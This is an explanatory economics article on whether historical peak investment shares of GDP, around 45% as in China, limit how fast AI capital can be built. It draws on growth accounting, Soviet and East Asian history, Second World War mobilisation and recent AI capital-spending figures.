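# Historical peak investment shares of GDP as a limit on how fast AI capital can be built

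## How an investment share limits the growth of capital

An economy can consume what it produces in a year, or invest part of it in buildings, machines and software with which to produce more later. The investment share is gross investment in a year divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP). No large economy has sustained a share much above 45%, roughly China's peak. This historical ceiling comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because data centres, chips, robots and the factories that make them are all capital, and people have to go without some consumption while the economy builds them.

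An investment share of GDP measures a flow of spending, but the question about AI is usually how quickly a stock of machines could grow. Calculating that growth from the investment share is simple but requires two more numbers: the amount of capital the economy uses per unit of output and the rate at which that capital wears out.

### What counts as investment

GDP is the total income that people and firms earn by producing goods and services in a territory during a year. It also equals total spending on final output, which consists of household and government consumption, investment, and exports minus imports. Investment here means gross capital formation, which is new fixed assets plus the change in inventories, before subtracting depreciation. The World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)*, a standard series for comparing countries, also includes valuables such as gold held as a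 store of value, which are normally a small part of the total.

*Chapter 11* of the United Nations' 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rules for statistical offices, defines a fixed asset as something that people have produced and that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. Coal can be stored for decades, but it isn't a fixed asset because it can be burned only once. Servers, the buildings that house them and the software they run are fixed assets. Electricity is not, and neither is land, since nobody produced it. A firm that buys another firm's used chips adds nothing to the country's total investment, because the purchase cancels against the sale. A technology company's capital budget can therefore exceed what the company adds to gross capital formation.

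Only net investment, which is gross investment minus depreciation, makes the capital stock larger. Depreciation is the fall in the value of fixed assets through physical deterioration, normal obsolescence and ordinary accidents, and the depreciation rate is the fraction of the stock lost this way each year. Obsolescence matters for computing because a chip in perfect working order loses value when a better one comes out. American depreciation came to $4.80 trillion in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of Fixed Capital*, so about a sixth of that year's GDP was needed just to keep the capital stock from shrinking.

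International comparisons still mostly use gross figures because, according to United Nations statisticians, net figures are harder to produce. Depreciation in business accounts generally does not fit the national-accounts definition, so calculating net investment requires estimating the value of the whole stock of assets. The World Bank warns that, even in gross figures, estimates of inventory changes are rarely complete and figures for investment by small unincorporated firms are usually unreliable. A difference of one or two percentage points between two countries' peak shares therefore deserves little weight.

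A country's investment share can also exceed its saving rate, the share of output not consumed. If residents save 25% of GDP and firms want to invest 35%, foreigners can supply the other 10%. The country then imports more than it exports, machinery included, and owes the difference. But under United Nations rules, whatever one party borrows another must lend, and the world has nobody outside it to borrow from, so its saving rate equals its investment share. A single country could pass 45% by drawing in enough foreign money, without its own households saving more, but the world could pass it only if people consumed less than 55% of everything they produced.

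### The accumulation rule

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts the American stock at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) uses a figure of $29 trillion for that year's GDP. The ratio is therefore a little above 3, and 3 is a reasonable round number for rich economies. The Bureau's data also imply a depreciation rate slightly over 5%.

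Now write K for the capital stock, Y for yearly output, s for the investment share and δ for the depreciation rate. In a year the economy adds sY of new capital and loses δK of the old, so the stock changes by

sY − δK.

This is the standard equation, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against very fast AI-driven growth, use it too. Dividing by K turns the change into a growth rate:

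growth of capital = s ÷ (K/Y) − δ.

The growth rate of capital equals the investment share divided by the capital-output ratio, minus the depreciation rate. The Australian economist Trevor Swan gave this rule, without the depreciation term, in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), a founding paper of modern growth theory. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5%, the rule gives the following results.

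| Investment share | New capital, relative to the stock | Growth of the stock after depreciation | Years for the stock to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 42 |
| 45% | 15% | 10% | 7 |
| 100% | 33.3% | 28.3% | 3 |

Raising the investment share from 20% to 45% of GDP a little more than doubles it, but capital grows six times as fast because the first 15 points only replace what wears out and the rest adds to the stock. Even in a society that consumed nothing and invested all of its GDP (bottom row), capital would grow by less than 30% a year.

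Explosive growth usually means growth in world output of at least 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu count only years in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, which excludes rebounds from disasters. Tom Davidson used the same 30% threshold in a 2021 report.

When the capital-output ratio is constant, output and capital grow at the same rate, so sustained explosive growth of 30% a year requires capital to grow by 30% a year too. With a ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5% a year, investment would have to be 3 × (30% + 5%), or 105% of GDP, which is more than the economy produces. At the historical peak investment share of 45%, the ratio would have to fall to 0.45 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.3. Each dollar of capital would then have to produce about 78 cents of output a year, compared with 33 cents today.

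The ratio of capital to output could fall because machines produce more or because they cost less to build. Historical investment shares are not evidence about either possibility, so anyone who uses a ceiling on the investment share to derive a maximum growth rate has to get an assumption about the ratio from somewhere else. The depreciation rate could also rise, because computers go out of date faster than buildings do, and this would slow growth. If the average rate rose to 15%, an investment share of 45% at a ratio of 3 would only replace losses, and the capital stock would not grow. Explosive growth would then need a ratio of 1.

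### Why a higher share speeds growth only for a time

An economy could not keep up the 10% rate in the table by investing 45% of GDP every year, because the capital-output ratio does not stay at 3 when the supply of workers is limited.

In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Robert Solow described the growth models that Roy Harrod published in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946. Those models treated the capital-output ratio as fixed by technology. Steady growth required the saving rate to equal that ratio times the growth rate of the labour force, which seemed to imply that a poor country with surplus labour could double its growth by doubling its saving. Solow found this implausible and built a model in which capital per worker could vary. Because capital has diminishing returns in his model, a higher saving rate raises growth only temporarily.

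Diminishing returns to capital means that each additional machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. A warehouse crew's first forklift lets it move far more goods, but the tenth mostly sits idle because there is no one to drive it. So when capital grows faster than the workforce, output grows more slowly than capital and the capital-output ratio rises. The same investment share then adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock, while wear still removes 5% of it. Capital growth slows until it is only as fast as labour and technology allow. A country that permanently raises its investment share grows faster for a time and ends up richer than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

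In an example by Swan, the labour force grows by 1% a year, there is no technical progress, and a thrift campaign doubles the saving ratio from 5% to 10%. Capital growth jumps from 1% to 2%. Since a 1% rise in capital raises output by only 0.4%, output growth rises from 1% to 1.4%, then gradually falls back to 1%.

Raising the investment share from 20% to the historical ceiling of 45% speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%, a common textbook value, and that labour and technology together support growth of 1.7% a year. Capital initially grows at 10% a year, but output grows at only 4.4%. After ten years, the capital-output ratio has risen from 3 to about 4.3 and output growth has fallen to 2.9%. Eventually the ratio settles at 6.75, growth returns to 1.7%, and output is 50% higher than it would otherwise have been. Because people now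 consume 55% of output rather than 80%, their consumption ends up only about 3% higher.

All this holds only if investment does not increase the supply of workers. Firms can buy more machines, but they cannot manufacture people, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu call labour "non-accumulable". Under full automation, where machines can do every task that human workers do, firms could build labour as they build other capital.

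Trammell and Korinek set out the simplest version, in which output is AK + BL. L is the human workforce, B is the productivity of each worker, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines produce nearly everything, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. This is the accumulation rule with A in place of output per unit of capital. Unlike output per unit of capital in that rule, A does not fall as machines multiply, so a higher investment share raises growth for as long as the share stays higher.

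Removing diminishing returns to capital does not by itself make growth explosive. If A is one third, which corresponds to a capital-output ratio of 3, then investing 45% of output gives 10% growth a year. That would be extraordinary for the world economy, but it is a third of the 30% threshold. Reaching 30% takes an A of about 0.78, the same 78 cents on the dollar as before. Land and minerals would also stay in fixed supply and could bring back some diminishing returns, although Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income.

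### A spending limit and an accumulation limit

The historical ceiling can constrain AI through a spending limit and an accumulation limit. The spending limit caps yearly AI investment as a share of GDP. If total investment cannot pass 45% of GDP, AI investment would have to stay well below that as long as houses, roads and power lines still need replacing. The accumulation limit caps how fast the whole capital stock can grow, which is the 10% a year in the table.

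A young industry's capital can grow much faster than the accumulation limit because it starts small and draws on the output of the entire economy. If AI equipment made up 1% of the American capital stock, it would be worth about $0.9 trillion. Ignoring depreciation, doubling it within a year would cost another $0.9 trillion, around 3% of GDP, and would increase the whole stock by only 1%. If AI equipment were 10% of the stock, doubling it would cost 32% of GDP. At 20%, it would cost 63%, well above the ceiling on investment's share of GDP.

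Something like the early part of this has been happening. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the total computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips doubled about every ten months for six years, or roughly 130% growth a year. American spending on all information processing equipment was still only $0.5 trillion in 2024, under 2% of GDP. Spending of that size fit easily within an investment share of 45%, and the 10% limit on growth of the whole capital stock did not stop one small part of it from growing faster.

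If AI spending doubled every year from its 2024 level while GDP grew by 2% a year, it would reach the ceiling of 45% of GDP in just under five years. If spending grew by 30% a year, it would take about thirteen years. After that, AI spending could grow no faster than GDP unless the ceiling rose, and how fast GDP could grow would depend on the accumulation rule. Computing capacity could still grow faster than spending, as it did in the Nvidia figures, where better chips account for part of the growth. If each dollar bought twice as much computing every year, capacity would keep doubling even if spending stayed flat.

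## The highest peacetime shares: the Soviet Union, East Asia and China

The historical ceiling of 45% of GDP is based largely on five years in China. China's investment share peaked at 46.6% in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*, which a commercial data service compiles from official statistics. The peak is nearly the same in the Penn World Table, which restates national accounts in prices common to all countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes that data as FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China*, which shows a share above 45% in each year from 2010 to 2014.

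No single series covers all the other candidates. CEIC's *Singapore Investment*, *South Korea Reference Year=2010* and *Thailand Investment* give official figures at each year's own prices. CEIC's *Japan Investment* starts only in 1980, after Japan's fastest growth, so the Japanese peak below comes from Holz's *China's Investment Rate* (2015), which uses an older edition of the Penn World Table. The Soviet figure comes from Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* (1988), a survey of Western research. It excludes inventories and is a share of gross national product (GNP), the income of a country's residents, which for the Soviet Union was close to GDP. The Global Economy's *USA* and IndexMundi's *World* reproduce World Bank data.

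| Economy | Highest share | When | Measure | Recent share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 27–29% | from about 1960 | fixed investment, share of GNP | – | Ofer |
| Germany | just under 40% | 1960 | common prices | 22.8% (Q3 2025) | Holz, CEIC |
| Japan | about 40% | 1973 | common prices | 27.6% (Q3 2025) | Holz, CEIC |
| South Korea | 41.4% | 1991 | national prices | 29.6% (Q3 2025) | CEIC |
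| Thailand | 45.0% | Q2 1995 | national prices, one quarter | 27.2% (Q4 2025) | CEIC |
| Singapore | 46.9% | 1984 | national prices | 22.5% (2025) | CEIC |
| China | 46.6% | 2011 | national prices | 40.5% (2024) | CEIC |
| United States | 25.1% | 1979 | national prices | 21.7% (2024) | *USA* |
| World | – | – | national prices | 26.4% (2020) | IndexMundi |

Thailand's peak looks too high because it covers a single quarter. Inventories swing widely from quarter to quarter, and the Thai share rose from 20.4% to 27.2% in the last quarter of 2025. CEIC's *South Korea Investment*, a quarterly series, peaks two percentage points above the annual series and includes a share of minus 18.8% for one quarter of 1964.

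A few smaller economies have invested more than 50% of GDP. PaintMaps' *Gross fixed capital formation (% of GDP) (World)*, an online map of national statistics, gives 60.0% for Mauritania and 54.2% for Bhutan in 2015. Much of the money in both countries came from abroad. Mining companies and international lenders financed projects in Mauritania, and India paid for most of Bhutan's large hydroelectric dams with grants and loans.

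Algeria is harder to set aside because it had about 40 million people at the time. CFI.co's *Total Investment by Country from 2012 to 2021* lists its investment share as above 45% of GDP for six years in a row, with a peak of 50.8% in 2015 and 2016. The state paid for this with oil and gas revenue and then, after the oil price fell in 2014, with foreign reserves. The fall in oil income also raised the ratio by holding down GDP while construction continued. Even so, Algeria kept its share above 45% for a year longer than China did.

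### Where the saving came from

Soviet planners decided how much the country would invest, and households consumed what was left, an arrangement Ofer calls compulsory saving. Consumption, including free schooling and health care, fell from 73% of GNP in 1928 to 64% in 1950 and 55% in 1980. In Ofer's figures, household consumption per person fell between 1928 and 1940, while the state quadrupled its education and medical services. Economists with later data have disputed that fall in household consumption.

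The Soviet state held consumption to about 55% of output, low enough to allow an investment share of 45%, about the historical ceiling. Investment never got near that share because defence took another 15–17% of GNP by the early 1980s, roughly a third of what remained after consumption.

Singapore's government required workers and their employers to pay into the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme, and by 1984 the combined contribution had reached half of a worker's wage, up to a cap. Budget surpluses and foreign companies provided more money for investment. According to CEIC's *Singapore Private Consumption*, household consumption fell from 90.4% of GDP in 1961 to 28.1% in 2022. The 2022 figure makes households look thriftier than they are, because a large part of Singapore's GDP is profit that belongs to foreign firms.

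Chinese households saved a great deal, and for many years state banks paid them little interest and lent the money at low rates to companies and local governments. Local governments also raised money by selling land and borrowing through companies they owned. In *Is China's High-Quality Investment Output Economically Viable?*, Pettis (2026) describes this financing as a transfer from households that subsidises state and corporate investment. He also traces how Beijing moved the spending from one sector to another to meet its growth targets. It paid for infrastructure after the 2008 financial crisis, then encouraged a wave of mortgage borrowing, and directed the banks towards manufacturing after the property market collapsed in 2021–22.

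### How far to trust the figures

Soviet planners also set prices, so any Soviet investment share depends on how one values capital goods relative to consumer goods. Ofer notes that the state cut sales taxes and raised subsidies on consumer goods, which made them relatively cheaper. Part of the fall in consumption's share therefore came from lower relative prices. The quantity consumed grew quickly for almost three decades after 1950, though more slowly than GNP.

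Using common prices can substantially change the measured investment share even in a market economy. For Singapore, FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore* peaks at 67.7% in 1982, far above anything in the national accounts. The gap is wider still for 1960, when the national accounts give 11.3% and the Penn World Table gives 46%. Common prices raise the share wherever buildings and machines are cheap relative to consumer goods, but a fourfold difference is hard to believe, and Singapore's large re-export trade may make its output unusually difficult to value. National prices are the better guide to what people gave up in order to invest, because they are the prices people faced at the time. Common prices are more useful for comparing how much equipment each country acquired.

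For China the two measures now agree to within a couple of points, but the estimates for earlier decades have changed. In the edition that Holz used, China's investment share hovered around 20% from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and then climbed to nearly 50%. The current edition shows a similar peak but puts the share between 33% and 37% throughout the 1980s, which makes the climb much smaller.

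China's official statistics have deeper problems. Local offices have estimated investment from how complete each project is, which is easy to manipulate, and superiors judge local leaders partly on investment growth. Holz describes some research suggesting that the official investment figure is too high and some suggesting that it is too low. Zhang Jun and Zhu Tian argue that the official accounts miss household consumption worth about 10% of GDP and count much of it as investment. If they are right, China's peak was nearer 37% than 47%, and Japan and South Korea peaked higher. But when Zhang, Zhu and Liu Fang recalculated fixed investment from project reports, following the statistical office's instructions, their 2012 figure was 64% above the official one. Taken literally, that would put investment well over half of GDP.

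Holz finds no way to settle the matter and keeps the official number because it is at least consistent with the rest of the national accounts. The lower estimate is more plausible, because project reports are prone to double counting across districts and include sales of land and second-hand assets, which statisticians then have to remove.

*China's high investment rate*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, divides China's investment of 45% of GDP in 2015–19 into 17% for public investment, 15% for business and 13% for housing. South Korea invested only 28% of GDP in 1976–80, but its businesses also invested 15%. China's total was 17 points higher because of spending on roads, railways and flats. The Chinese peak is therefore poor evidence that an economy could put 45% of its output into servers and robots. It does suggest that AI investment could grow a lot by displacing other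 kinds of investment, without any rise in the total.

### What countries got in return

Growth accounting is the usual way to ask whether a country grew because it used more capital and labour or because it used them better. It splits growth into three parts:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + productivity growth.

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and productivity growth is the growth that remains after subtracting the first two terms.

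Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) applied this method to East Asia and found surprisingly little productivity growth. Singapore's output grew by 8.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, and productivity accounted for 0.2 points of that. In South Korea the figures were 10.3% and 1.7 points. Paul Krugman had already used Young's early results in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) to compare Singapore with the Soviet Union. Singapore had raised its investment share from 11% to over 40% and the employed share of its population from 27% to 51%. It could not double either share again, so Krugman expected growth to slow, as Soviet growth had.

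The Soviet half of the comparison is solid. Ofer attributes 76% of growth from 1928 to 1985, and all growth after 1970, to additional inputs. Growth fell from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% in the early 1980s. The case for Singapore is weaker, because the return on capital should have dropped sharply if the country had accumulated capital without becoming more productive. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) found no such drop in what capital actually earned, and estimated productivity growth more than two points a year higher than Young's method implied. China doesn't fit Krugman's description very well either. Of its 9.8% annual growth between 1979 and 2013, Holz attributes 4.0 points to capital, 0.9 to labour and 5.0 to productivity.

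The Soviet strategy failed badly, while other countries invested even more without failing to the same degree. Ofer's explanation starts with Soviet capital growing faster than output even after the investment share stopped rising around 1960, which raised the capital-output ratio. By the accumulation rule, if the share stays at 28%, a rise in that ratio from 2 to 3 reduces new capital from 14% of the existing stock each year to 9.3%.

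But Easterly and Fischer (1994), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, point out that capital also grew faster than output in Japan and South Korea, which did far better. After they adjusted for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. They argue that this was because Soviet producers were bad at using machines in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages go up by 1% relative to the cost of capital. A common textbook assumption is 1, but Easterly and Fischer estimated about 0.4 for the Soviet Union.

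That difference is large when a country relies on capital for its growth. In an economy where capital earns a third of income, quadrupling capital without adding workers raises output by 59% if the elasticity is 1, but by only 26% if it is 0.4. At the lower elasticity, no amount of further capital could bring the total gain above 31%.

*The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found a simple econometric error in the estimate and showed that correcting it changes the results substantially. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but reported that a modified model still gives a low elasticity of substitution. Nobody has established why substituting capital for labor was so hard, or whether central planning was to blame. Substitution is the crucial point for AI, since a machine that can do a worker's job is by definition a good substitute for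 the worker. The better AI gets at doing workers' jobs, the less we can infer from the Soviet slowdown about what a high investment share would achieve.

A cruder measure of return is the incremental capital-output ratio, or ICOR, which is the investment share divided by the growth rate of GDP. It measures how much investment accompanies each extra unit of output. China's official growth rate fell from 9.6% in 2011 to 5.0% in 2024, so its ICOR rose from 4.9 to 8.1. Analysts often cite such a rise as proof of waste.

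Some of it is arithmetic. If capital and output grow at the same rate g, the accumulation rule implies

ICOR = (K/Y) × (1 + δ/g).

A slower-growing economy spends more of its investment on replacement, so its ICOR rises even if every machine is as productive as before. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5%, a fall in growth from 9.6% to 5.0% raises the ICOR from 4.6 to 6.0. That accounts for a little under half of China's increase. The rest could reflect waste, ordinary diminishing returns or a shift towards housing. The American ICOR was 7.8 in 2024, when growth was 2.8%, and few people take that as a sign that the United States invests too much.

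Holz is sceptical of the ICOR for related reasons. It runs into the thousands when growth is near zero, and it makes a country with long-lived factories hard to compare with one that mostly buys software. In Holz's sample, China's ICOR rose more slowly than those of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but the sample ends in 2011, before China's growth rate halved.

### Has China invested too much?

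Pettis thinks so. He defines overinvestment as spending on a project that uses up real resources worth more than the value it creates, which can be true even of an excellent, well-run railway. GDP counts the cost of the railway when workers build it. If the owner then keeps the railway on its books at full cost, the loss stays hidden for years and output looks higher than it is.

Pettis answers defenders who cite China's infrastructure, booming exports and technological advances. By his definition those achievements do not settle the question, because Japan in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1970s also built impressive things before long periods of stagnation or debt crisis. He also includes the Soviet Union, saying that debt derailed it and that its economy had collapsed by the early 1980s. That overstates the case. In Ofer's figures the Soviet economy was still growing by 2% a year then, and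 the main causes of the slowdown were exhausted inputs and poor technology.

Holz makes a more substantial case for the other side. In 2011 a Chinese worker had 23% as much capital as a German worker and 20% as much as an American one, so China had plenty left to build. Three-quarters of investment was outside state-owned units in 2013. Credit supplied only 12% of the money for fixed investment in 2014, while firms' own funds supplied 70%.

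The financing figures can understate borrowing because they record how money reached a project. If a parent company borrows and passes the loan to a subsidiary, the money can count as the subsidiary's "own funds". China's private debt had reached 199% of GDP by September 2025, according to CEIC. Pettis regards the rise in debt as very strong evidence of unproductive investment, because Chinese banks lend mostly for investment, and productive investment should raise GDP along with debt.

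A country that invests heavily in long-lived assets can see its ratio of debt to GDP rise for a long time without wasting anything. Suppose a firm borrows $100 for equipment that yields $10 a year, after running costs, for 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, those earnings are worth about $125 today, so the investment is a good one. In its first year, it still adds $100 to debt and only $10 to GDP. Fifteen years of rising debt alongside falling growth is worrying, but it doesn't show how much of the investment was bad.

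Pettis's view of housing has held up better than Holz's. Holz expected urbanisation to support residential investment for another twenty years, but the property market collapsed about six years later. Holz was right that China's total investment share would fall slowly. He reported a share of 46% of GDP for 2014, and ten years later it was still above 40%.

### Why the shares stopped where they did

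China did once run into something like a physical limit on how much a poor country can take away from consumption. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's crash industrialisation campaign, the state took grain from the countryside and moved farm workers into steel and construction. In the Penn World Table, the investment share nearly doubled, from 22% in 1957 to 41% in 1959. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, and by 1962 the share was down to 13%.

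At their later peaks of about 40%, Japan, Germany and South Korea were much richer, and their consumption was growing. Germany's share stayed near or above 35% for 12 years and Japan's for more than two decades. All three shares fell as the countries caught up with the technological leaders and ran short of projects with such high returns. Holz called raising China's share beyond its peak "historically unprecedented, economically questionable, and probably politically impossible". None of these objections is physical, and the economic one would be much weaker if AI capital earned a far higher return than another motorway does.

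Singapore's experience suggests that a rich economy has room to invest a larger share of GDP. Its households consumed 28% of GDP in 2022, and by 2025 its investment share was less than half of its 1984 peak. Much of the difference went into a trade surplus, so Singapore was lending abroad what it could have invested at home.

The world's investment share has been far below China's. Raising it from 26% of GDP, its 2020 level, to 45% would take about $20 trillion of additional investment a year at today's level of world GDP. Most countries would have to reach investment shares at the same time that only a few have ever reached.

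## How fast spending can shift: war economies and AI investment today

China and Singapore took decades to raise investment above 40% of GDP. During the Second World War, governments redirected that much of their output within two to four years, so people cite the war as evidence that a rich economy could shift quickly to building AI.

### What the war economies managed

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) compares military spending in six countries as a percentage of national income. The Soviet figures use 1937 prices. Weapons became cheaper and food more expensive during the war, so current prices would greatly understate the Soviet burden.

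| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

American military spending rose by 31 percentage points between 1941 and 1943. The Soviet Union managed 44 points between 1940 and 1942.

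When the United States mobilized for World War II, it had workers and factories left idle by the Depression, an advantage it lacks today. Harrison estimates that its GDP grew by 59% between 1940 and 1944. The military took 42% of output by 1944, but the output left for everything else was only about 6% smaller than in 1940. In the Soviet Union, which was losing territory to the German invasion, GDP fell by a third in two years and the output left for civilians fell by about 70%. An economy near full employment would have to take most of the resources for an AI build-out from other uses.

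Germany and Japan reached the highest shares, about three-quarters, in 1944, and then both economies collapsed. Harrison traces the failures of Japanese and Italian mobilisation largely to lost imports. Blockade cut these countries off from coal, oil and other materials that domestic spending could not replace. An AI build-out that relied on Taiwanese chips would have the same weakness.

### Why this was not an investment boom

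Most of the money counted in these percentages bought munitions or paid and supplied soldiers. It added nothing to the country's capacity to produce later, so the percentages are not investment shares. Private investment fell from $18.0 billion in 1941 to $5.6 billion in 1943, then rose to $28.1 billion in 1946, according to FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment, Total for United States*.

According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, the US government paid for defence plants, equipment and tooling and then handed them to private firms to run, because the profit motive often wasn't enough to get new plants built. Government money covered about two-thirds of wartime spending on industrial facilities.

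Today's accounting rules treat tanks and warships as fixed assets. Even with these included, private and government investment together came to only a little over a fifth of American GDP in 1943, about the same as now. The war is good evidence of how fast a government can redirect output, but not of how much capital an economy can build.

### Did mobilisation make industry more productive?

The traditional view is that the war taught American industry to produce more efficiently. Shipyards and aircraft factories needed fewer hours for each unit as they built more. *The Impact of World War II* (Field, 2017) cites the economist Robert Gordon's argument that mobilisation laid the foundations for growth after the war. If Gordon is right, a rushed AI build-out might partly pay for itself through what firms learned from it.

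In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), economic historian Alexander Field uses growth accounting to estimate that manufacturing productivity fell by 1.4% a year over that period, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Factories had to switch abruptly to products they had never made, amid shortages and hoarding. When the war ended, they stopped making those products, so most of what they had learned was no longer useful.

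Any estimate for the war years depends on how one values weapons that had no market price. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth less, some of the extra cost was inflation and real output was lower than it looked. Wartime statisticians lacked the data to decide, so they assumed that munitions prices were flat.

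*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948. Both were close to peacetime years, since only about 5% of the real defence spending of 1940–45 had occurred by December 1941. Gordon remains sceptical, but the comparison is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require putting a price on military goods such as bombers.

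However, it may partly measure wasted capital rather than inefficient work. By Field's figures, government-owned plant added 50% to the manufacturing capital stock in 1944 and still added 32% in 1948, when some of it was specialised for goods that nobody was ordering. Data centres could be wasted in the same way if firms rushed to build them for a kind of AI that customers then stopped wanting.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar argument

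In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, by 2027. His essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, projects world AI investment doubling every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He offers several precedents to show that such sums are feasible.

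| Precedent | Size, according to Aschenbrenner | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo programme | 0.4% of GDP in peak years | A government will fund one urgent project, on a much smaller scale |
| Telecoms, 1996–2001 | nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars | Private investors will build a network ahead of demand |
| British railways, 1841–50 | 40% of a year's GDP in total | One technology can absorb about 4% of GDP a year for a decade |
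| China | over 40% of GDP a year for two decades | A country can sustain very high investment across all industries |
| Borrowing in the Second World War | over 100% of GDP in Britain and Japan, over 60% in the United States | Governments can raise enormous sums in an emergency |

The railways are the best match because private investors put the money into a single new technology. American figures are similar. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) puts railway construction at about 2.5% of GDP on average in the 1870s and 1880s, with a peak of nearly 5%. Investment in information technology rose from 3% to nearly 5% of GDP in the late 1990s. These figures suggest that the forecast of $1 trillion a year was ambitious but not outlandish.

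China's 40% and the wartime debts are weaker support. The 40% covers every kind of investment. The debts built up over several years, so American borrowing of 60% of GDP over four years would be about 15% of GDP a year. Borrowing also doesn't supply any steel or chips.

The $8 trillion for 2030 has no precedent. It would be about 7% of today's world GDP, or more than a fifth of American GDP if the United States paid for it alone. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter constraint. He estimated that AI in 2030 would need as much power as the United States produced in 2024.

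Ahamed draws a gloomier lesson from the railways. Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of American railway construction, and by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line. He raised only $14 million and began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank failed in September 1873. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had stopped. The boom ended at about 5% of GDP because lenders lost confidence, while total investment was still far below any ceiling.

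So far, AI spending has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rises from $226 billion in 2024 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. This is an increase by a factor of 3.3, the same as in his projection.

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will more than double to $957 billion in 2026. Spending would then grow by about 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, which would end the annual doubling.

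### What a national project would add

A government could try to speed up AI investment. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) worked out what an American national project could build. Both work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year today. For the Apollo years they use NASA's whole budget, which reached 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today.

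Three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, assuming that a fifth of the money goes to things other than hardware and that the computing a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. A separate calculation, based on pooling the chips Nvidia was likely to sell in the United States, gives about 3 × 10²⁹. The headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. The analysis leaves out any rise in chip prices from the extra demand, and a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt supply.

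Private spending has since overtaken this scenario's $244 billion budget, and four American companies will spend about three times that amount in 2026. An Apollo-sized project would now be useful mostly for pooling chips that rival firms hold separately. Berg and Ho thought that pooling alone would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year.

### What companies spend and what the United States builds

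Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of American GDP, and forecast $755 billion, or 2.4%, for 2026. That forecast is already a little low. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spenders, which exclude Oracle, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect from Oracle gives about $800 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.

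These are worldwide budgets compared with one country's GDP. They also include warehouses, offices and land. But they can miss data centres that the companies lease from others, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

The part spent on AI inside the United States is much smaller. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates it at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–22. To isolate AI, Epoch AI counts computer purchases above their earlier trend and adds data-centre construction and networking equipment.

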